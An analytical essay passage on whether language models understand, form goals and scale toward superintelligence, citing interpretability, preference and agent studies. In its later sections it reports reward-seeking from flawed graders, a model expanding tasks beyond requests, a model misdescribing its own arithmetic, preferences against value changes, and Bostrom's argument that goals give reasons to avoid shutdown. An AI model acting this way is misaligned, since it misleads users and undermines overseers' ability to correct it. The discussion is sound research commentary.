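In mathematics, a model can easily retry a problem and have each answer checked exactly. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 10% of attempts. With 22 attempts, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and a checker can pick out the correct answer. Without a checker, someone would have 22 confident answers, about two of them right, and no way to tell which. In work such as running a company, there may also be no second attempt. The same model could therefore be extraordinary at mathematics but of little use as an adviser.

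Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of superintelligence, doesn't find this restriction very reassuring. He argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. *Understanding AI* suggests instead that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so models that solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

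Both could be right. Faster software and better scores are easy to test, and Yudkowsky's argument needs little more than that. Planning a wedding takes judgement, and proving theorems doesn't show that a model can do it. Defenders of the scaling argument must also assume that the sense of direction a model needs to find a long proof is the same one people use where nothing checks their steps. The proofs make that assumption more plausible, because a model with a bad sense of direction would not have found them, but they cannot establish it, because developers can train that sense in mathematics with millions of graded attempts.

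People also still choose most of the problems. Claude found its August result while attempting something else, but a person had set the original task, and people compiled OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems. Zvi is impressed by the October results but grants that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures. The two computer scientists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis disagree about how long this will last. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ramamohan Paturi says that people can still shape the frontier of research. Russell Impagliazzo expects AI to solve most of the problems and people to verify and explain the solutions, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

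## Do language models understand what they write about?

Critics can accept every proof of 2026 and still deny that language models understand anything. Whether they are right depends on what "understand" means, and the two sides often use the word for different abilities. Someone who understands the word "lever", for example, can point to an actual lever, work out what happens if the pivot moves closer to the load, recognize that a wheelbarrow is a lever, and recite the definition. People usually have all these abilities, but a language model might have one without the others, so each needs its own test.

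### Connecting words to things

Bender and Koller's claim that no system can learn meaning from text alone rests on a thought experiment from 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and after a while it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. The conversation goes well until the other islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon to fend off an angry bear. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to, so it has no useful advice.

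Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their story has only the expressions, so they argue that it cannot learn the link from this data, however clever it is.

Any current chatbot can give reasonable advice about bears and sticks. The octopus overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model learns from text in which millions of people describe bears, sticks and how to fend off a bear with a stick. The thought experiment therefore underrates what text can teach, though Bender and Koller could reply that giving good advice is not the same as understanding meaning.

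Text also constrains what words can refer to. Suppose a model has learned only which of the four compass directions are opposite and which are adjacent. Eight ways of matching the four words to the real directions fit those facts. If someone shows the model which way is north, two remain, and if they also show it east, only one does. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the structure of concepts learned from text matches the structure of the physical domain. If so, a model needs only a little contact with the world to settle what its words refer to.

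Today's systems have some contact with the things their words refer to. Many of them learn from images as well as text, and an agent that deletes a file can check that the file is gone. Bender and Koller's premise of a system that learns from form alone no longer describes these systems well. The remaining disagreement is partly about how to define "meaning". If meaning requires an intention to communicate, a system without intentions means nothing by its words, and no test of performance could show otherwise.

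The 2021 "stochastic parrot" paper, which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, was mainly about the costs and dangers of large models. It also argued that people attribute meaning to fluent text, so fluency is poor evidence of any meaning behind it. That is still a good caution, but the parrot metaphor is also a factual claim about how models choose their words, and researchers can now test it by looking inside the models.

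### Is language separate from thought?

In 2024 the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, with Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, argued in Nature that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. The brain regions that process language show little activity while people do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Some people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage can still calculate and play chess, and some people with serious reasoning problems speak fluently.

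Benjamin Riley applied this to AI in an essay for The Verge in November 2025. He argued that if language is not thought, scaling up language models will not produce intelligence. He added that a language model would have nothing left without language, whereas people who lose language can still think.

The brain evidence shows that humans keep the two abilities in different places, but not what a network has to build in order to predict text that thinking people wrote. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe what one group of researchers found inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 using the same group of 28 neurons it uses for weekdays and ordinary sums, and turns 14 back into February. This seems similar to the division Fedorenko found in the brain,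 with arithmetic handled separately from wording.

Riley's comparison also proves little, because text is a language model's only contact with the outside world. Someone who knew a person only through letters would likewise lose all evidence of that person's thinking if the letters stopped. Piantadosi, one of Fedorenko's co-authors, has argued elsewhere that language models capture important aspects of meaning, so one can accept the neuroscience without accepting Riley's conclusion.

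### A board inside the network

Researchers can most easily check whether prediction leads a network to build a world model when that world is very small. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A player places a disc on an 8 × 8 board to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network never saw a board or the rules, but nearly every move it predicted was legal.

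Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe got almost every square right, which shows that the information was present but not that Othello-GPT used it. To test whether it did, they changed the internal activity until the probe classified a disc as the other colour, without changing the list of moves. Othello-GPT's predictions switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board. A system that had learned only which moves tend to follow which would not be expected to do this.

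Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network also relies on its world model when it learns something new. They randomly labeled every Othello position 0 or 1, trained a network on a few of the labels, and looked at its predictions for the rest. If the network relies on its world model, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different answers. Both checks are necessary because a network that always answers 0 would pass the first and fail the second.

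The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Training had rewarded them for predicting legal moves, and they generalised from those moves rather than from the whole board. This is compatible with Li's result, because a network can represent the board and use that representation for the task it was trained on without relying on it for anything else.

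### Orbits without gravity

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits in the 17th century, using ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a single force that weakens with the square of the distance. When Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on examples of that force, it predicted the forces badly. The formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

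Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, put much of the blame on the way the data represented space. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own token. To an untrained network, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as bins at opposite edges of the solar system. Gravity depends on distance, so the network first had to learn which bins were close together, and it managed this only roughly after 20 billion tokens. In a simpler setting, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map grows with the number of bins V and shrinks with the amount of data D:

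error ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues then gave the network plain coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited its input to the most recent positions. With the first two changes it learned Kepler's ellipses, and with the third it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can continue the curve, but one given only the most recent positions has to compute the planet's acceleration.

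Both sides can cite these results. Transformers can clearly learn the force, so Vafa and colleagues had not found a fixed limit. But adding more data was an inefficient remedy, and the efficient one came from people who already knew that the next moment of an orbit depends only on the present one. Also, neither network was a language model. A language model can read Newton's law in many textbooks, so the question is whether it uses the law when it should.

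### What Claude does before it answers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked for this kind of structure in a real language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement for its network from units called features, each of which tends to represent one concept. They then traced a path from question to answer by calculating how much each feature contributed to activating later ones.

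Queloz and Beckmann retell the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen. Asked to name one more symptom to check for, Claude chose visual disturbances. The woman's symptoms had activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, which then activated features for its other symptoms. Claude therefore did not reach its answer only through words that often appear together in medical texts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, Claude instead asked about decreased appetite, a symptom that fits its second guess, a disorder of the bile ducts.

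Claude also planned ahead, even though it outputs one word at a time. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" activated before it wrote the first word of the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

Claude uses separate pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works as long as the estimate is off by less than five. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

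The mismatch shows that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately, so a model's good explanation is weak evidence that it works the way it describes or will get the next case right. The mismatch doesn't prove that Claude fails to understand addition, because people cannot always report how they reach an answer either.

Queloz and Beckmann think this is typical. They describe a language model as many mechanisms of uneven quality that contribute to one answer. They cite a study of the older model GPT-2 in which twenty searches for the part responsible for a task found several different parts, each sufficient alone. We expect a person who explains a thing well to be able to do it, but they argue that inferring one ability from another in this way is unsafe for language models. The evidence from Claude is also limited, since each traced path only approximates how a small model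 from 2024 produced a single answer.

Much less is known about how these structures change with scale. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one while they reasoned in four fields. Anderson counted the independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in their internal activity. For legal reasoning the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, which he reads as reorganisation. It hardly moved for science (237 to 235) and stayed at 501 for mathematics. Because 501 appears for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both, it looks more like a ceiling in the measurement than a fact about mathematics. The two models also come from different versions of Llama, so size may not be the cause of the differences. The study is weak evidence that scale changes how models reason, and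 it does not support the claim that scale changes nothing.

### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. Asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme, and when questioned, it agreed that the word did not rhyme. The researchers call this a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

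Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fit the concept, to produce examples, and to edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

| Model | Wrong when judging examples | Wrong when producing them | Wrong when editing them |
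|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | about 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report twice these values in the first column, so that a model guessing yes or no would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this inflates the result. The post also halves the other two columns, which the researchers had not doubled.

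The post makes a better objection to the premise of Mancoridis and colleagues that a person who can define a haiku can also write and recognise one. Students often memorise definitions they can't use. The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gap between defining and using a concept is peculiar to machines. Some of the "errors" may also be disagreements, because the psychology examples were Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were overreacting, and hired experts decided which biases the posts showed. Even so, the critic doubts that people who could define these concepts would misuse them 20 to 30% of the time, and that doubt seems right.

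In another test, the researchers asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, did so in under 2%. But when o3-mini graded its own answers to exam-style questions, it was wrong about a third of the time, no better than other models. On the same task, one Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

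These models are all old now, and there seems to be no rerun of the same test on the models of late 2026. Related tests give mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was unlikely, although the rule was the same. Later reasoning models do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects them. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares answering a question about what a character knows with using that knowledge to predict or judge what the character does. On one set of stories, models were 21 to 72 points worse at the second task. On another, the gap was under nine points, and on a third, one model did better at the second task than the first. The researchers closed part of the gap, so at least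 some of it comes from models failing to use an ability they have.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) provides the clearest trend. It tested models on calculations altered so that the textbook method no longer applied. Counting only problems whose original version a model could solve, the weakest of nine setups failed 36% of the altered versions and the strongest failed 3%. One alteration still misled seven of the nine, which gave exactly the wrong numbers the researchers had predicted. In another case, a model correctly labelled a quantity as an average over a layer and then used it as the flow at the surface, which amounts to a potemkin. These failures are real but become less common as models improve, so they support the gap objection less than they did in 2025.

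### Have the models already reached human level?

In February 2026 Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it does. They define general intelligence as breadth across many kinds of thinking with depth in each. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way. Johnson of UC San Diego, their university, describes their three tiers of evidence: conversation that passes for human, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They held that models had reached the first two. In one experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The four did not require the third tier, which few people reach, and the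 proofs of the following autumn arguably meet it in mathematics.

Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that language models lack a world model. They hold that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, which is a low standard. Vafa's network could predict where a planet would go from a new starting point but not the force acting on it, so whether it had a world model depends on which questions a world model is supposed to answer.

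The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that behaviour is not enough to establish intelligence. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. This is correct as a point about concepts but weaker as a point about machines anyone could build. A table covering every question of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, would need about 10^470 entries, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A system of practical size has to use procedures that cover many questions at once. Maudlin replies, citing language models, that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the universe, but whether language models are unintelligent is the question in dispute.

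Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, agree that similar behaviour can come from different processes, and they offer evidence. When people and models rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people withheld judgement and models tended to answer confidently. This finding is useful because a test that scored only the final ratings would miss the difference. Their dismissal of the mathematical results is now less convincing. They wrote before the autumn proofs, and argued that some problems on Erdős's list had stayed open because they were obscure. That explanation does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

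*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects mainly to the question, because human-level intelligence consists of several related abilities and the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. Psychologists define intelligence more strictly, as a common factor behind scores on many different tests, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that people arguing about AGI have largely ignored this definition.

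### Facts and words

Even if both sides agreed on everything a model can do and how it does it, they could still argue about whether words have meaning without an intention to communicate, whether a process very unlike human thought counts as intelligence, and whether "human-level" applies to a system that surpasses people at mathematics and fails at other things. These disagreements are about words and don't affect the extrapolation to superintelligence, which depends only on ability.

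Experiments can settle other disagreements, such as whether a network represents the Othello board, whether it relies on that representation in a new task, and whether models stop misusing concepts as they improve. The answers bear directly on the scaling argument, because a model that has one ability but lacks another may score well on a test of the first and fail at a job that needs the second.

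Queloz and Beckmann argue that there is often a factual question behind the verbal one of whether a model "understands". They imagine a doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from an AI model. She could call it pattern-matching and refuse to ask whether the model understands the disease, but she would still have to decide whether the pattern follows the causes of the disease or only the way people write about it. The model's 95% score on a medical benchmark doesn't settle this, since she consulted the model because the case is unusual. The answer is a fact about the model's internal workings. Researchers found such an answer for Claude and preeclampsia, but they needed a laboratory with full access to the model, and she has to treat the patient now.

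## Do language models form goals of their own?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks language models lack goals, which he considers the essence of intelligence. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that a system without a goal merely behaves. He based this view on AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel answered that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton rejected this because predicting changes nothing in the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

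He concluded from this that pretraining gives a model no standard for judging what to say. A chess player can tell a good move from a bad one because good moves lead to winning, but a model in pretraining learns what a person said in some situation without learning whether it was a good thing to say.

Sutton seems right that pretraining alone gives a model nothing to achieve, though his argument is slightly incomplete. Having no influence over what you predict doesn't rule out intelligence, since weather forecasters don't influence the weather and forecasting takes intelligence. But a forecaster can decide to collect more data, while a network in pretraining can't choose what to read next.

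Patel's better reply was that developers now add reinforcement learning, and that a model winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad appears to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that people can give a model the goal of finding a proof. He did not think this would extend far, because mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn what its actions lead to.

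The evidence since then counts against Sutton, at least for small artificial worlds. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra had to act, watch what happened, work out the goal and then reach it. Sutton could still object that the model's network stays the same while it plays, so what it learns is kept only in its notes. But it is hard to describe the model's play without mentioning a goal.

The dispute is confusing partly because people use "having a goal" to mean several different abilities. A good employee works hard at an assignment, keeps the same priorities from one assignment to the next, and can decide what to do when nobody has assigned anything. A system could have any one of these abilities without the others.

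### Working towards an assigned goal

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

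Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give 15 cm, the model's measuring skill is good enough for 18 cm, and it actually builds 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. The score measures how fully a model uses the skill it has, so a model that measures poorly can still score 1, and one that measures well can score near 0.

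The researchers tested each of a model's skills separately and simulated how well the model would do if it used them all. One skill was estimating the height of a block from noisy measurements. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements is off by only about 0.2 cm, and the models could take any number of measurements.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell short of its full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the ranking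 reflects a lasting trait of each model.

Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be balancing those aims against the goal in the prompt. They measured only how models pursued the goal in the prompt. They also could not properly test the reasoning models of early 2025, which kept making up the replies that the test software was supposed to give.

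Agents have since worked for 88 hours on a single theorem, so lack of persistence is no longer an obvious weakness. We can't infer their score on this measure from that, because a much stronger model could waste the same share of its abilities and still succeed. But the scaling argument depends on results, and those have improved enormously on assigned, checkable tasks.

### Keeping the same priorities

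Holding a goal over time requires preferences that fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain each model's choices. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

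P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is how much the utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x's average utility is one point higher than y's and both have a σ of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Their choices also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models did so in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

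Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also ranked futures lower if their own preferences had changed in them, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of models resisting such changes. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, which, if true, means that scale alone supplies part of what critics say is missing.

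Three studies from June 2026 weaken that conclusion. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) repeated the method on five models and 50 outcomes, but placed each choice inside a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. In a companion experiment on preferences between countries, rewording the question had little effect, as earlier work had found, but changing the task had a much larger effect.

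The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes changed little across settings, so saving a life ranked above receiving money in every one. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically differed by a factor of 2.47 between settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

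These results mean that nobody can infer a model's aims from its answers in one setting. The models may still have stable values. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it thinks such a post would say, as a speechwriter might, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this from a real change in preference. The most capable of the five models was also the most sensitive to setting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale makes values steadier.

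In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model would rather cure a mild disease than receive a painting, it should also prefer curing a serious disease to receiving the painting. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from weakest to strongest, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison only if a stronger version never did worse than a weaker one.

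| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. But the largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one, so consistency did not rise steadily with size. All three models were more consistent when given time to reason. This fits the broad version of the scaling argument, which includes chains of thought, better than the narrow version, which relies on bigger networks.

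In the third study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences affect anything besides answers to questions about preferences. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. They then told each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome had been promised.

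The judges preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. An explicit appeal to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best. They also took the sponsor into account, writing worse entries when the prize money would go to something plainly harmful. A person who cared about an outcome would usually try harder to bring it about. On these results, the rankings describe how models answer when asked to choose, but are weak evidence of goals that guide their other work.

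### Agents that set their own goals

Some researchers have tried to build goal-setting into machines. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others work on "autotelic" agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Oudeyer, 2022) describes them as agents that can choose what goal to pursue in a world without rewards.

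The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the usual procedure. The agent observes its situation, picks a goal, tries to reach it and stores what happened. It scores its own attempt and learns from the score. It can also relabel failures. If it meant to put a block in a box but left it on a shelf, it can count the attempt as a success at putting blocks on shelves. Finally, it updates the set of goals it can imagine and its rule for choosing among them. It moves from easy goals to harder ones, much as a child does in play. Oudeyer thinks language suits this purpose well, because an agent can combine known goals into new ones by combining words.

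An agent's goals can be its own even if a programmer wrote the rule for choosing them. Sceptics will deny this, but their standard is too demanding, because people did not choose their basic drives either. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that every autonomous system gets its first goals from outside, from a programmer or from evolution. On this view, an agent is distinguished by the further goals it develops from its experience. A capuchin monkey, for example, has an inborn goal of finding food, and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone.

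Sutton's account of goals is similar. He calls the reward arbitrary, since a chess program's reward is winning and a squirrel's may have to do with nuts, and he would add a built-in reward for understanding the world better. A long-term goal produces shorter-term ones because the learner comes to predict how likely it is to succeed and treats each rise in that prediction as a small reward. Someone who wants to build a company over ten years can therefore learn from each step that brings success closer.

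### What models do without a task

Language models set themselves goals if the software keeps running them. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six leading models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, then ran each in three separate trials of ten rounds, with a memory that lasted between rounds.

GPT-5 and o3 started projects in every trial. In one, o3 decided to study ant colonies, which find short routes because ants mark good paths with scent. It came up with a second, negative scent for bad paths, worked out some of the mathematics, wrote code to test the idea and found four bugs by reading through the code without running it. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized about its own nature in all three trials, and Grok 4 did something different in each. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and design rather than to self-awareness.

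The instructions themselves gave the model a goal of sorts, because they described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) likewise argues that in all such experiments the agent picks its immediate goals, but only within limits set by its system prompt and software.

Weaker models mostly act aimlessly when they have no specific task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or old, a folder of realistic public-service records, such as proposals for a city budget. The records contained problems that needed attention, including pending reviews and gaps in the data. With instructions such as "Do what you want", the models read the files in 96.9% of runs, but in 80.3% they wrote nothing and kept going until they ran out of turns. They spent more than a quarter of all their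 turns rereading files. In 32.4% of runs the model remarked that it needed an instruction. When the researchers asked for a summary of the files, the models produced something in 86.0% of runs.

Producing output did not show that a model had a purpose either. Apertus-8B, a small open model, produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, but most of the files it wrote were empty boilerplate of the "hello world" kind. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably the most capable model in the experiment, worked on one of the real problems in 87% of runs, compared with about 3% for the other nine models together. But in 35% of its runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. Although this is only one model, its results suggest that the method does not itself cause models to fail to find work.

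In the AI Village, a public experiment, the group AI Digest has several times told leading models to pick their own goals. *Choose your own goal!* (AI Digest, 2025) lists generative art and news digests among the results from October 2025. That December, the agents first documented supposed computer bugs at great length, until an organiser pointed out that most were the agents' own mistakes. They then built some useful tools (AI Digest, 2025). In February 2026, the organisers told the agents that the previous week's goal was over and that it was time to choose another (AI Digest, 2026). The agents could evidently find things to do, but the organisers decided when they should choose a new goal.

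*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) proposes testing this by removing every prompt, schedule and outside event and seeing whether the system still does anything. On its scale from 0 to 5, three task agents, including Claude Code, scored between 2.3 and 2.4 while working and between 0.6 and 1.9 while idle, and everything they did when idle came from a schedule. The only system that passed was one Presgraves built, and he did all the scoring, so the ranking deserves little weight.

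The test also measures the surrounding software more than the model. A few lines of code can keep a model running, as in Szeider's experiment. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that looks for work once its user has been away for 30 minutes, under a policy that forbids payments, publishing and destructive changes. Companies have good reasons not to sell agents that start projects unasked, so the idleness of current products is poor evidence that models cannot choose goals.

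There are also signs that newer models favour some tasks over others. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's choices between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the results, Mythos Preview was the first of the company's models to prefer tasks that leave it more freedom to act. Zvi reports in *Fable and Mythos* that a later model, Mythos 5, showed the strongest preference yet for difficult, creative and beneficial tasks. Given Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, such a preference may not make the model seek out these tasks.

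### Aims that nobody intended

The strongest evidence that models acquire goals of their own comes from slightly flawed training. Suppose a model is trained on 100 tasks, and the grader gives the highest score to the answer that serves the user on 98 of them but makes a mistake on the other two. A model that aims to serve the user gets full marks on 98 tasks, while one that aims to get a high score gets full marks on all 100. Reinforcement learning will therefore favour the second model, although nobody intended this. The problem should be worst on judgement tasks, where the grader is often another model with its own biases.

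OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, may be an example. Zvi considers it very intelligent but very unwise. He says it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant, and that it often expands a task beyond what the user asked for. Staff at Every, a company that tests new models on its own work, complained that it stopped too soon on large programming jobs, and none of those who tried it switched back to it.

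Several people who gave it hard mathematical problems, however, were delighted with it. On a benchmark that includes a score for alignment (roughly, how well a model respects what people want), it got 37.6%, four times the previous best, partly because it asks for permission before acting and doesn't leak personal data. Zvi has a low opinion of that measure, but his own case rests largely on reactions collected from users, who are not a random sample.

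Even if the complaints are accurate, they have two possible explanations. Astra might be bad at working out what people mean, which would be a gap in understanding. Or it might understand them and still produce what graders liked in training, which would be an aim. An experiment could help to tell these apart by stating the user's wishes unambiguously, describing a grader with different tastes, and checking which of the two the model satisfies.

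Success on ordinary tasks would not settle whether a language model has formed goals of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, because appearing helpful may be useful to a system with other objectives.

A model that sought reward would have an aim that the user did not assign and the model did not deliberately choose. The human liking for sugar arose in a similar way, when evolution favoured it because sweet food helped people survive. People now pursue sweetness for its own sake, even when it harms them. If models do seek reward, then current training can produce lasting aims, contrary to the gap objection. But such aims would do little to support the case for scaling, because a system that pursues high ratings instead of good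 answers would fail at the tasks that are hardest to grade.

### Does superintelligence need goals?

Sutton relies on McCarthy's definition of intelligence, but a commenter in the discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that the goals in that definition need not be the intelligent system's own. The commenter adds, "An intelligent servant is quite conceivable." A servant has to understand instructions, make plans and notice when a plan is failing, but someone else can choose the goals.

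The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a more general argument, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligent system wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence would not lead it to find this goal silly, because intelligence helps a system reach its goals but does not determine what they are.

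Steven Pinker drew a similar distinction in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so there is no reason to expect a highly intelligent machine to want power over people. In his view, the desire to dominate comes from evolution by competition, and engineers design machines for other purposes.

Bostrom and Pinker agree that intelligence does not bring particular goals with it, but they draw opposite lessons. Bostrom worries that, for the same reason, a machine may not want what people want. He adds that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even if it has no desire for power itself. Pinker's argument therefore works well against the idea that machines will become tyrants just by becoming clever. It is weaker against the worry that a machine will pursue a badly chosen goal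 too well, and the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra describe a mild version of that problem.

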